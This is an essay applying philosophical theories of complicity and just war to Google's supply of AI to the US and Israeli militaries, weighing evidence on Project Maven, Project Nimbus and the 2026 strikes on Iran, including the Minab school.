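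Collins and de Haan think Kutz's principle still holds people accountable for too much. Suppose three siblings set out to protect the youngest in the family from a bully. Two scold the bully, and the eldest, to their surprise, beats him up. Under the principle, all three are accountable for the beating, though perhaps not equally. Collins and de Haan propose that people answer for more of one another's acts the more they share intentions, influence one another and know what the others are doing. They are writing about members of groups, but the idea also applies to suppliers. A company working beside its customer would answer for much of what the customer does, and a company shut out of the customer's network for much less. That seems fair, except that a supplier could reduce its responsibility by not finding out what its customer does, so the proposal needs a further rule about ignorance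 that is the supplier's own fault.

John Gardner, who was professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, took the opposite view on making a difference. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), he argued that accomplices, like principal wrongdoers, change what happens, but do so through the principal. Someone who leaves a toddler locked in the house without food for a month kills her, whereas someone who fails to stop a poisoner from killing her may be complicit in the poisoner's killing. Help that has no effect on the principal is only attempted help, which may be wrong in itself but isn't complicity. On this view, Google was not complicit in the 2017 strikes if its software never reached the analysts who chose the targets.

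Gardner's view has trouble with help that turns out to be unnecessary, as when a burglar borrows tools but would have got into the house without them. Gardner answers that the lender has still added a burglary that she assisted, and that she can't cancel it out by pointing to the one that would have happened anyway. Kutz (2007) replies in *Causeless complicity* that this makes it too easy to count as making a difference. Someone who hands a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of a green one also replaces one murder with a slightly different one, but the shirt plainly contributed nothing to the killing.

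Gardner could say that the tools helped and the shirt did not. That seems right, but then what matters is whether the tools helped, and the swap of one crime for another explains little. Kutz's main example is the American government lawyers who wrote memoranda after September 2001 defending abusive interrogation. He thinks much of the abuse would probably have happened without them, and that they are complicit anyway. For Kutz, it is enough that help is of a kind that could have contributed.

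### Contributing from the outside

Lepora and Goodin require less of an accomplice's intentions than Kutz does. On their account, a person is complicit if they contribute to another's wrong voluntarily and not by accident, and know, or are at fault for not knowing, that their act contributes and that what it contributes to is wrong. The accomplice need not want the wrong to happen or join in a common project. Lepora and Goodin object that Kutz blurs the difference between participating, which is done from the inside, and contributing, which can be done from the outside. For example, the United States could contribute to Britain's war effort against Germany by lending it ships, without joining the war.

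Lepora and Goodin also differ from Gardner in that they think a contribution is enough if it might have mattered, even if it didn't. If a second assassin stands ready in case the first one's gun jams, her presence counts even when the first shot kills. Lepora and Goodin judge acts by what the agent could expect beforehand, since morality is supposed to guide people who don't yet know how things will turn out.

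Lepora and Goodin's test fits a supplier best because it can be applied to what the company knew when it signed the contract. Companies usually sell to earn money and have no particular wish for what the customer does next, so a test that required a supplier to join the customer's project would clear most of them. Gardner's test requires evidence that the product helped in a particular operation, which armed forces seldom publish.

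The drawback is that it takes very little to be complicit. Almost any company that knowingly supplies an army with a record of serious wrongs will have what Lepora and Goodin call "a case to answer". Hugo Slim, a specialist in humanitarian ethics who reviewed *On Complicity and Compromise* in 2013, thinks the low threshold is useful because it makes organisations examine their choices before they have gone too far to turn back. But the low threshold also makes "complicit" a weaker accusation than protesters usually intend. Calling Google complicit doesn't establish how much blame it bears, which is most of what people want to know.

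### The formula for blame

Lepora and Goodin treat an accomplice's blame as a function of four things: how bad the wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for contributing, how large the contribution is, and how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Reagle gives the relation between them as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

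Take a company that makes pumps and sells some to a chemical firm, which uses them to dump toxic waste in a river.

**Badness** is how bad the dumping is, not how wicked the people who do it are. Lepora and Goodin illustrate the difference with Sam, who forces Jim to shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress.

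**Responsibility** depends on whether the pump maker acted voluntarily, whether it knew that its pumps would help with the dumping, and whether it knew that the dumping was wrong. If any of these is missing altogether, responsibility is zero. Knowledge includes what the company could and should have known, so it is at fault for missing something that a reasonable effort would have revealed, but not something it had no way of discovering. In *Digital complicity* (2018), Reagle applies this to Facebook and the spread of political misinformation. Facebook neither planned the propaganda nor wanted it, and nobody coerced it, so its responsibility depends on what it knew. A former vice-president admitted that executives "kind of knew something bad could happen". Reagle argues that such ignorance may be negligent, in which case it is no excuse.

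**Contribution** depends on several factors, according to Lepora and Goodin. The main one is centrality, the share of the likely routes to the wrong, weighted by probability, on which the contribution is necessary. Suppose that, if the firm dumps its waste, there is a 50% chance that it will use the pumps, a 30% chance that it will send lorries at night and a 20% chance that it will open an old drain. The pumps are necessary only on the first route, so their centrality is 0.5. Proximity also matters, so the pump maker's contribution counts for less if many decisions and accidents still lie between the sale and the dumping. It counts for more if the sale cannot be undone, if the pump maker helped to draw up the plan, or if it keeps adjusting its work to what the firm is doing.

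**Shared purpose** is a matter of degree, because a supplier may have several reasons for selling. The pump maker may want only the money, or it may also own part of the chemical firm and want to get rid of its waste cheaply.

Suppose the pump maker sold freely but did not look closely enough at how its pumps would be used, so its responsibility is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Let the badness of the dumping be 10 and the contribution 0.2, which is much lower than the centrality because the sale was far removed from the dumping.

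| Pump maker's situation | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells for the money alone | 0.8 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Also wants the waste dumped | 0.8 | 10 | 0.2 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Sells under complete coercion | 0 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, 0.8 × 10 × 0.2 gives 1.6. Wanting the waste dumped adds 0.8 × 3, or 2.4. Coercion reduces the total to zero whatever the other figures are. The numbers only illustrate how the factors combine, since no one has a unit for badness or a method for scoring responsibility. A company can deserve blame without any bad purpose, and a small contribution to a grave wrong can deserve more blame than a large contribution to a petty one.

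The formula has flaws even as a sketch. It adds 2.4 for someone who shares the purpose but contributes nothing, although Lepora and Goodin would not call that person complicit, so one has to check for a contribution before doing the sum. It also doesn't multiply shared purpose by badness, so wanting a massacre would add no more than wanting a petty theft unless the figure for purpose already reflects the difference. Slim calls the framework "a bit clunky" but thinks it will help organisations reason about their own predicament, and both points apply here.

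### When the complicit act is the right one

The book grew out of an exchange Lepora had after giving a medical talk in a poor country at war. A young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when committing rape, and she said yes. Her answer might protect a victim from disease, but it might also have made her complicit in what he did.

Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong always counts against an act, but that the act can still be right if something else counts more heavily in its favour. Oskar Schindler consorted with Nazis and contributed to the German war effort, but he also saved about 1,200 Jews. In 1994, aid organisations fed people in Rwandan refugee camps controlled by perpetrators of the genocide. Lepora and Goodin think it more honest for people in such positions to admit that they helped with a wrong than to deny it because their intentions were good.

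The philosopher Gregory Mellema disagrees, arguing in *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (2016) that the contributing act that makes someone an accomplice is always blameworthy. Slim expects some readers to find Lepora and Goodin too liberal, or too ready to let good consequences settle the matter. Part of the disagreement is about how to use the word "complicit". Gardner, for example, would hear at least some of people's justifications before deciding whether to call them complicit. Lepora and Goodin's usage has the advantage of keeping the harm in view while we weigh the good.

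If Google's Kent Walker is right that working with governments on national security helps democracies, that may justify Google's contribution through the classified deal, but it doesn't show that Google made none. Lepora and Goodin also allow such a justification only if there is no other way to achieve the greater good, so Google would have to show that it could not have served democracies as well on stricter terms. Gardner adds that people can rely on a benefit to justify what they did only if it figured in their reasoning at the time, so a company can't justify a sale by a public good it thought of afterwards.

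### Does causal contribution come in degrees?

The formula assumes that causal contribution comes in degrees, which some philosophers doubt. Much of the debate concerns civilians in war. Several theorists say it is wrong to attack munitions workers and propagandists because they contribute too little to the threat, which assumes that some contributions are larger than others.

In *Causal Contribution in War* (2020), Helen Beebee and Alex Kaiserman propose a way to measure how much each cause contributes to an outcome. Their example is a car crash that needed both a drunk driver and a rainstorm. Neither caused the crash more than the other, just as Terry Pratchett did not "author" *Good Omens* more than Neil Gaiman did. But the drunkenness may have contributed more to the crash, just as Pratchett may have contributed more of the book's ideas. To measure each contribution, they take the probability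 of the crash given each cause on its own and divide it by the sum of the two probabilities. If the crash was 90% likely given the drunkenness and 20% likely given the rain, the drunkenness contributed 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.82, and the rain about 0.18.

The result is reversed with a violent storm and a slightly tipsy driver. How much something contributes depends on the circumstances, including the other causes. Beebee and Kaiserman conclude that driving munitions to the front may contribute a lot to a threat in one situation and very little in another, so their measure cannot support neat moral lines between kinds of activity. They take no position on whether degrees of contribution affect anyone's liability.

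Carolina Sartorio argues in *More of a Cause?* (2019) that causation does not come in degrees, and that the appearance of larger and smaller causal contributions is an illusion philosophers can explain away. But Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024) point out that medical scientists try to determine how much smoking, diet and environmental toxins each contribute to a person's cancer, and that everyday talk also suggests that causation comes in degrees.

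Lepora and Goodin don't need to settle whether causation comes in degrees. Centrality measures how likely it is that the wrong will depend on the help, and proximity concerns the decisions and accidents still to come. Both can vary even if causation does not. If Sartorio is right, one could rename the contribution factor and still use it in mostly the same way. Beebee and Kaiserman's result is a bigger problem for anyone judging Google, because it rules out a verdict by type of product. The size of a supplier's contribution depends on the case, whether it sells bombs, bread, or a language model that may both write memos and sort targets.

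### Can a company be a moral agent?

All this assumes that Google is the kind of thing that can deserve blame. The philosopher H. D. Lewis was sceptical of collective guilt and held that each person answers only for their own share. If he was right, "Google is complicit" would be shorthand for a claim about certain executives and engineers.

Most recent writers on the subject accept that some organisations are agents in their own right. Collins and de Haan use Christian List and Philip Pettit's influential account, on which an organisation is an agent if its decision-making procedure lets it hold, reliably and fairly consistently, something that works like beliefs and goals. The oil company BP, for example, can be said to believe that lower safety standards will raise its profits if it acts as though they will and is disposed to accept what follows from that. An organisation does not need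 feelings or a mind like a person's to be an agent, but to deserve blame it must also be able to understand moral reasons and act on them.

Google seems to meet these conditions. Its 2018 principles, and the ethics review before it left the drone-swarm contest, show that it has a procedure for considering moral reasons, so it is fair to blame the company if it ignores them.

If an organisation cannot itself be complicit, the charge falls on the people who approved the contracts, and they may be to blame even if it can. Collins and de Haan hold that blame for an organisation neither entails nor rules out blame for its members. Reagle similarly calls for separate assessments of Facebook's employees, because they differed in what they knew and did. Google could therefore be complicit even if some of its engineers are not, such as those who, like Liguori, worked on something else.

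### What a verdict on Google needs

To show that Google is complicit, a critic has to identify an unjustified act by a customer, since a death in war is not automatically a wrong. Google must also have contributed to that act, or have sold something that was likely to contribute to it. The contribution may be indirect, and the customer's own decision will come between it and the harm.

To be complicit, Google must also have known, or been at fault for not knowing, what its products were helping to do and that it was wrong. The network's secrecy may excuse ignorance of a particular operation, but not of facts that Google could have learned before it agreed to the secrecy.

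To be complicit, a supplier must have acted voluntarily. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic put pressure on Google in 2026, but Google risked only lost business, which is much less coercive than a gun to a bank teller's head. Google had also been rebuilding its defence business for years before the blacklisting. At most, the pressure somewhat reduces its responsibility.

A supplier's purpose can add to its blame but not reduce it. Google says it is proud to support national security, so it shares the Pentagon's general aim of defending the country. But it can share that aim without wanting an unlawful strike or the surveillance of innocent people, and nothing Google has said or signed suggests that it wants either.

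## What harm has been done with these systems, and how much of it involved Google?

The United States and Israel have both used AI to help choose targets in campaigns where civilians died. That alone doesn't implicate Google, because other companies and the armies themselves supplied much of the software.

The table grades the evidence linking Google to each use. A link is "shown" if documents or a confirmed statement establish it, "reported" if it rests on journalists' sources, and "inferred" if the timing or the product merely makes it plausible. It is "absent" if the evidence points only to other suppliers.

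| Period | Use of AI | Documented harm | Link to Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Maven's first fielding, in Somalia | No civilian death identified | Inferred |
| 2018 to early 2020 | Maven in Afghanistan | No civilian death identified | Reported |
| From October 2023 | Israeli targeting in Gaza | Heavy civilian deaths | Access to Google's cloud shown; use in strikes inferred |
| From late 2023 | Israeli face recognition in Gaza | Wrongful detention | Reported |
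| February 2024 | US strikes in Iraq and Syria | One civilian death confirmed by the US | Absent |
| From 28 February 2026 | US strikes on Iran | 157 people killed at one school | Absent |
| From late April 2026 | Gemini on classified networks | None published | Access shown; use in strikes absent |

Google's Maven contract ended in 2019, almost five years before the strikes of February 2024. Google reached its classified agreement two months after the Iran war began. The worst harm linked to Maven therefore happened between Google's two periods of work for the Pentagon's targeting and intelligence staff.

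### Somalia and Afghanistan

Maven's team had promised to put AI into a combat zone by the end of 2017, and did so that December. Allen (2017) wrote that the first algorithms supported drone missions against the Islamic State. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) placed them at an undisclosed site in the Middle East. But Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 history of the programme, puts the first deployment in Somalia, where American forces were mainly fighting al-Shabaab.

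Manson is probably right. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa* (2018) quoted a Maven officer as saying that the software had been in use in Africa since December and that the team had updated it there about six times in five days. Government Executive also reported six updates, over about eight days, at an undisclosed site. The two accounts seem to describe the same trial. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people.

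Officials and users disagreed about how well the software worked. General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Maven, said it correctly identified about 60% of objects after a few days and about 80% after just over a week. According to Manson, the labels flickered on and off because the software judged each video frame separately, and the special operators soon disconnected it. A Maven contractor then helped them adjust it, and during a live raid it detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book.

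Google was not the only company working on Maven by then, and its main testers were not due to start until the following June, so the link to Google in Somalia is only an inference.

The evidence for Afghanistan is better. Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, and Kraus writes that Google's algorithms supported the work there until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained the same algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Google's contribution therefore outlasted its contract, despite its employees' victory in 2018.

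Nobody has publicly identified an Afghan strike that relied on Google's detections, let alone an unlawful one. A critic can still argue that Google supplied something likely to help with such strikes, which is enough for complicity on Lepora and Goodin's account but not on Gardner's.

One member of the Maven team has argued that Google did harm by leaving. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul, made without Maven, killed ten civilians. The team member wrote on LinkedIn that the civilians would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Better software might have spotted the children near the car. But the analysts who followed the driver that day could already see the car and the man. They mistook an aid worker's errands for a bomb plot, and labelling the objects correctly would not have corrected that mistake.

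### The student killed in al-Qaim

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. It was the first time the military had publicly said this about particular strikes.

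One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, and the British newspaper The Independent made his case public through a joint investigation, published as Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) and The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026). The military had conceded in late 2024 that it had "more likely than not" killed civilians in the strike. It sent the family a two-line letter of condolence but, his brother said, no compensation.

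It is unclear whether AI chose the target that killed him. Central Command first told the investigators that it had no indication of AI use at any point in the targeting. It then undermined that answer by saying it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, concluded that the military is not keeping records that would let it trace the intelligence behind a target. If so, a supplier would be unlikely to find out whether its product had contributed to a particular death.

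The facts of his death are also disputed. His brother told Airwars that a missile had hit a parked car a few metres from him. But Tawfeeq's *‘We hold the US responsible,’ says brother of Iraqi student killed* reports that in 2024 the family told CNN they thought a secondary explosion had killed him, after the strikes hit houses where a militia stored weapons. Most of the local sources that Airwars collected called him a civilian, though one listed him among a militia brigade's dead. The military accepts that it killed him by mistake and says its analysts made no errors in vetting the target. His death may therefore have been a lawful accident and not a wrong in which anyone could be complicit.

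Google appears to have had no part in it. Its algorithms had been out of use for four years, and nobody has reported that any of its code remained in the version of Maven that Moore described.

### The strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, according to CSIS. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, by the White House's count, they had hit more than 13,000 after 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day, well below the opening rate, presumably because the first day drew on targets planners had already prepared. Manson, who reported that Maven was in use, cautions that the figure of 1,000 "doesn't have to be because of AI".

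The language model in the system was Anthropic's Claude. Klare writes that commanders could use it with Maven to draw up lists of targets by type and rank them by importance. Manson describes a narrower role in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, saying that language models were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding targets in images. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. It later emerged that xAI's Grok had also been in use within Maven.

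By 10 March the Human Rights Activists News Agency had counted more than 1,200 civilians killed in Iran, 194 of them children, according to The Independent. The count covers the whole bombing campaign, and nobody has separated out the deaths that involved AI.

The worst known case is the Tomahawk missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab on the first morning of the war. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). The mission's figure is preferable because its investigators worked independently of both governments, and because a local prosecutor counted almost the same number, 156.

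In September the mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require, and the mission did not accuse anyone of setting out to kill schoolchildren. It reached a similar finding about Lamerd, where an American missile scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, which makes it hard to dismiss the mission as friendly to Iran.

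The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for Minab, but Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the inquiry's early findings showed a violation of the laws of war, because the military had not taken all feasible precautions. Minab is therefore the clearest case of a probable wrong on which to judge a supplier.

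### What part did AI play at Minab?

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence had not been updated to reflect the change. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike and that it reflected human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same, citing other sources. It added that a reviewer comparing old and new satellite images could have noticed new walls and a separate entrance.

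Later reports described a larger role for AI. Klare describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the targeting software displayed such alerts (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). An analyst had also recorded that the building was a school, but planners missed the note, according to the technology site The Decoder.

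In September, a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's review found that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists four causes that these officials gave: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Its headline mentions only AI. The Pentagon had not published its review by late October, though an unnamed general had submitted a first version in April, according to lawmakers cited by KEYT.

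Both humans and AI may have contributed to the mistake. If these accounts are right, people failed to update a record, the software turned it into a recommendation, and other people approved the recommendation too quickly. Software can contribute to such a mistake without making an error of its own, because it lets an outdated record be used for targeting before anyone checks it. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that would not show how much the recommendation influenced the decision.

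Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Some targeting experts hope that automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps will catch similar errors. If Google's models are used for these checks, they may prevent some wrongful strikes while speeding up the rest of the campaign.

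Google's AI plays no part in any of these accounts of the Minab strike. Pentagon staff could already use Gemini for unclassified work when the war began, so some of those involved may have used it for routine documents. But Maven runs on classified networks, and Google did not agree to supply AI for those networks until 27 April.

### Has Gemini been used in later operations?

No published evidence shows that Gemini has helped to select or strike a target since April. Neither Google nor the Pentagon has described any use of it on the classified networks, and it may not have reached the Maven Smart System. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that adding models to classified systems takes a lot of work, which makes a delay likely.

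This lack of evidence supports Google only weakly. Military uses of AI do sometimes become public, as when anonymous sources revealed Claude's role in the Iran war within days. But the Pentagon would have little reason to announce a use of Gemini, and Central Command could not say whether it had used AI in a strike two years earlier, even though it had investigated that strike.

### Gaza and Project Nimbus

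Unit 8200, an Israeli army intelligence unit, built the country's best-known AI targeting systems. The Gospel proposes buildings to strike, and Lavender marks people as suspected militants. According to Airwars, Lavender at one stage identified 37,000 people, and an intelligence officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The army denies that it had a policy of killing large numbers of people in their homes and says it assesses every strike. Journalists have not established that either system runs on Google's software.

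Google's connection is Project Nimbus, the cloud contract it shares with Amazon. In April 2024 TIME reported that it had seen an unsigned copy of a draft contract under which Google would charge the Israeli defence ministry for consulting. According to the draft, the ministry already had a "landing zone" in Google Cloud, a secure entry point for storing and processing data and using AI services, and wanted Google's help to give more of its units access to automation tools.

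The Washington Post reported in January 2025 on internal documents in which Google employees tried to meet the ministry's requests for more AI in the weeks after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In November 2024 an employee asked for access to Gemini on the army's behalf, so the army could build an assistant to process documents and audio. These documents are good evidence of demand and of Google's willingness to meet it, but they don't show what the army did with the tools.

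Gaby Portnoy, then head of Israel's cyber directorate, said in early 2024 that Nimbus was making remarkable things possible in the fighting, WIRED reported that July. He declined to elaborate. Portnoy had an interest in praising the project, and he did not distinguish Google's services from Amazon's. Still, his remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that Nimbus has nothing to do with the war.

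Google says that the Nimbus contract is not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence services, and that ministries must obey its terms of service. This could be true even if soldiers used the cloud every day for logistics or medical records, or if a targeting unit used it, since a contract can permit a use at which it is not "directed". Google's lawyers had worried about such uses before the company signed. It is still unknown which military units use Nimbus, what data they keep there, and whether any of that data has been used in a strike.

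A second reported use did not depend on Nimbus. In March 2024 The New York Times described a face-recognition programme that Israeli intelligence ran in Gaza with software from Corsight, an Israeli company. Officers said they also used Google Photos, the free photo-storage service, uploading pictures of known people and searching for the same faces in other images. One officer said Google's matching worked better than rival technology when only part of a face was visible.

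The newspaper's sources said the programme sometimes marked civilians as wanted militants. Soldiers picked out the poet Mosab Abu Toha at a checkpoint in November 2023, and he said they beat and interrogated him before releasing him two days later. It is not known whether Google Photos helped identify him. Google replied that the product does not identify unknown people in photographs. That is accurate but does not address this use, in which officers supplied the identities and needed Google only for the matching. Of the documented harms, this one has the most direct reported link between a Google product and the people harmed, though Google never sold the product to the army for that purpose.

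### What the speed and accuracy figures measure

Figures about AI targeting often appear beside figures about civilian deaths, which can suggest that one explains the other. Most of the speed figures count different things. On a record day after Russia's invasion in 2022, the US army's 18th Airborne Corps passed Ukraine 267 "points of interest" found with Maven's help, Kraus reports. These were possible targets, and Ukraine decided whether to strike them. In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the intelligence agency that ran much of Maven, said Maven could support 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. The 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran were actually struck.

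An anonymous official at the same agency told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models had multiplied that speed by five. If the system started at just under 100 targets a day, as Manson has reported, it could now handle almost 5,000. This estimate of capacity relies on a claim from inside the programme, and the Iran campaign averaged far fewer targets a day.

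The main source on Maven's accuracy is Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility (Air Force Times). These figures are hard to reconcile with a senior Maven team member's claim to Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human." However, the data are two years old, and the software has probably improved since.

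Neither kind of figure can show how many people died wrongly. An accuracy rate measures how often the software recognises a truck as a truck, not whether the truck belongs to a militia, whether a commander relied on the label, or whether the strike was lawful. At Minab the missile hit the building on the list, and the mistake was about who used it, so a system with perfect object recognition could have made the same recommendation.

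Speed also matters because a faster campaign can carry out more strikes, which means more wrongful strikes if the error rate stays the same. If one strike in 100 wrongly hits civilians, a campaign of 1,300 strikes would produce 13 wrongful strikes, and one of 13,000 would produce 130. The larger campaign would have to cut its error rate to one in 1,000 to do no more harm than the smaller one. Better intelligence might achieve some of that reduction, as defenders of Maven expect. Testing their claim would require a count of wrongful strikes with and without AI, which the Pentagon has not published and, judging by its answers about al-Qaim, may be unable to compile.

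## When is it wrong to supply an army at all?

Complicity requires a wrongful act. If an army shoots down a missile aimed at a city, the company that built its radar has helped do something good. The charge against Google therefore depends partly on when armies may use force, and on what a supplier should do when it expects its customer to use force rightly in most cases and wrongly in some.

### When force is justified

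Most philosophers who think that war can be justified accept roughly the same conditions, known as just-war theory. *Ours to question why*, by the Oxford philosopher Cécile Fabre, finds the same conditions in British parliamentary debates. A war needs a just cause, such as resisting an invasion or stopping a humanitarian disaster, and reliable evidence that the cause exists. It must be necessary, meaning that nothing less harmful would do, and proportionate, meaning that the harm is not excessive compared with the good. Those who fight must also minimize harm to civilians.

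Philosophers disagree about whether soldiers who fight by the rules for an unjust cause do wrong. *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Barry and Christie, sets out the two main positions. Michael Walzer holds that leaders are responsible for the decision to go to war and soldiers only for how they fight, so a soldier may kill enemy soldiers even in an unjust war. Jeff McMahan replies with the case of a police officer who shoots at a murderer to save the murderer's victims. If the murderer shoots back and kills the officer, he can't plead self-defence, and McMahan thinks soldiers on the unjust side are in the same position.

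The two positions have similar implications for a supplier. If McMahan is right, every killing in an unjust war is wrong, even a perfectly aimed strike on a barracks, so accurate software is no defence. If Walzer is right, the soldiers may be innocent, but their leaders still did wrong by starting the war, and a company that equips it contributes to that wrong. So if the United States had no just cause for attacking Iran in February 2026, the companies behind the Maven Smart System contributed to a much larger wrong than the bombing of the school in Minab.

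Fabre also points out that the law does not settle the matter. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was unlawful, yet the laws of war don't forbid Russian soldiers to kill Ukrainian soldiers. A supplier that agrees to "any lawful government purpose" may therefore assist individually lawful killings in a war that should not have been started.

### The case for supplying

The best philosophical argument for having an army starts from the duty to protect other people. In *War, Duties to Protect, and Military Abolitionism*, Fabre imagines a child drowning in a pond while the only bystander cannot swim. The bystander has no duty to do the impossible, but if they could have foreseen the danger and easily learned to swim, they were wrong not to. Fabre argues that citizens likewise sometimes have a duty to use force to defend one another, or foreigners facing massacre. If they can foresee such attacks and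 can't meet them without a standing army, they have a duty to maintain one, provided that the burden is not excessive. An army may also protect people by deterring attacks.

Fabre writes about citizens and states, but if a country must have an army, it would be odd to say that nobody may equip it. If she is right, supplying an army is not wrong in itself, and the 2018 letter's demand that Google never build warfare technology was too broad. Her argument does not give any particular company a duty to sell, or to sell on whatever terms the army prefers. She also says her argument is compatible with Western democracies reducing their armed forces.

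Robert Work, who had set up Maven, defended Google's involvement in June 2018, shortly after the company said it would leave. According to Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018), he called video analysis "the absolutely least objectionable thing" the Pentagon could have asked for. Twenty-one analysts working full-time on one drone-camera system, Gorgon Stare, got through only 15% of its footage. Work accepted that the software might lead to "us taking a shot", but said it might also save 500 Americans, allies or innocent civilians. He thought the protesters had created "an enormous moral hazard to themselves", by which he seems to have meant that they would share responsibility for deaths the software could have prevented.

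The following year he added that AI could reduce civilian casualties and friendly fire, and that China and Russia would adopt it whatever the United States did. General Jack Shanahan, who had run Maven, said at the same event that without an army fully equipped with AI the country would face "an unacceptably high risk of losing" its next major conflict (Defense One's *The Pentagon is ‘Absolutely Unapologetic’ About Pursuing AI-Powered Weapons* (2019)). In a lecture and interview reported in the U.S. Naval War College's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Director Tells Naval War College Audience*, he explained that future battles would move much faster than the wars of the previous 20 years in the Middle East, and that an army without AI could not keep up.

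Robert Work was right that refusing to help can also lead to deaths. But his figure of 500 was an illustration, and he did not estimate how many people Maven would save. Better object recognition spares civilians only when poor recognition is what endangers them, and that does not seem to have been the case at Minab or in Kabul.

The argument for deterring China also justifies less than it seems to. Deterring a major war is a good reason to own the software, but the United States has used Maven in Somalia, Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Iran, and each of those campaigns needs its own justification. A supplier persuaded by the danger of a war with China should expect the army to use its product in other wars first.

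Demis Hassabis of DeepMind gave a similar defence after Google dropped its weapons pledge. He told Axios (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025) that, with democratic values under threat, the company was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely suited. His examples were defences against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks. He named cybersecurity and biosecurity again at a staff meeting in January 2026, according to TechSpot. These are the easiest kinds of military work to justify, since they protect people without killing anyone, but Google's April contract is not limited to them.

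Even Jack Shanahan, a supporter of Maven, wrote in 2026 that no language model "in its current form" should be considered for a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and called the idea ludicrous (Marcus, in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*).

### The case against

Absolute pacifists think all killing in war is wrong, so in their view anyone who knowingly helps an army kill is complicit, however good the cause. Few people accept this, because it would forbid arming the victims of an invasion or a genocide. Other critics of war don't rely on so strong a claim.

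*Noncombatant Immunity and War-Profiteering* (Bazargan 2017) summarises Janina Dill and Henry Shue's argument that most enemy soldiers contribute too little to an unjust war to lose their right not to be killed. If so, a war can be justified only as the lesser evil, and the deaths of enemy soldiers must count about as heavily as those of civilians. Bazargan thinks this leads to contingent pacifism, the position that a just war is possible in theory but that no war is just given how armies actually fight. Bazargan rejects their premise and mostly sides with McMahan, who holds that soldiers who serve an unjust cause do become liable to attack.

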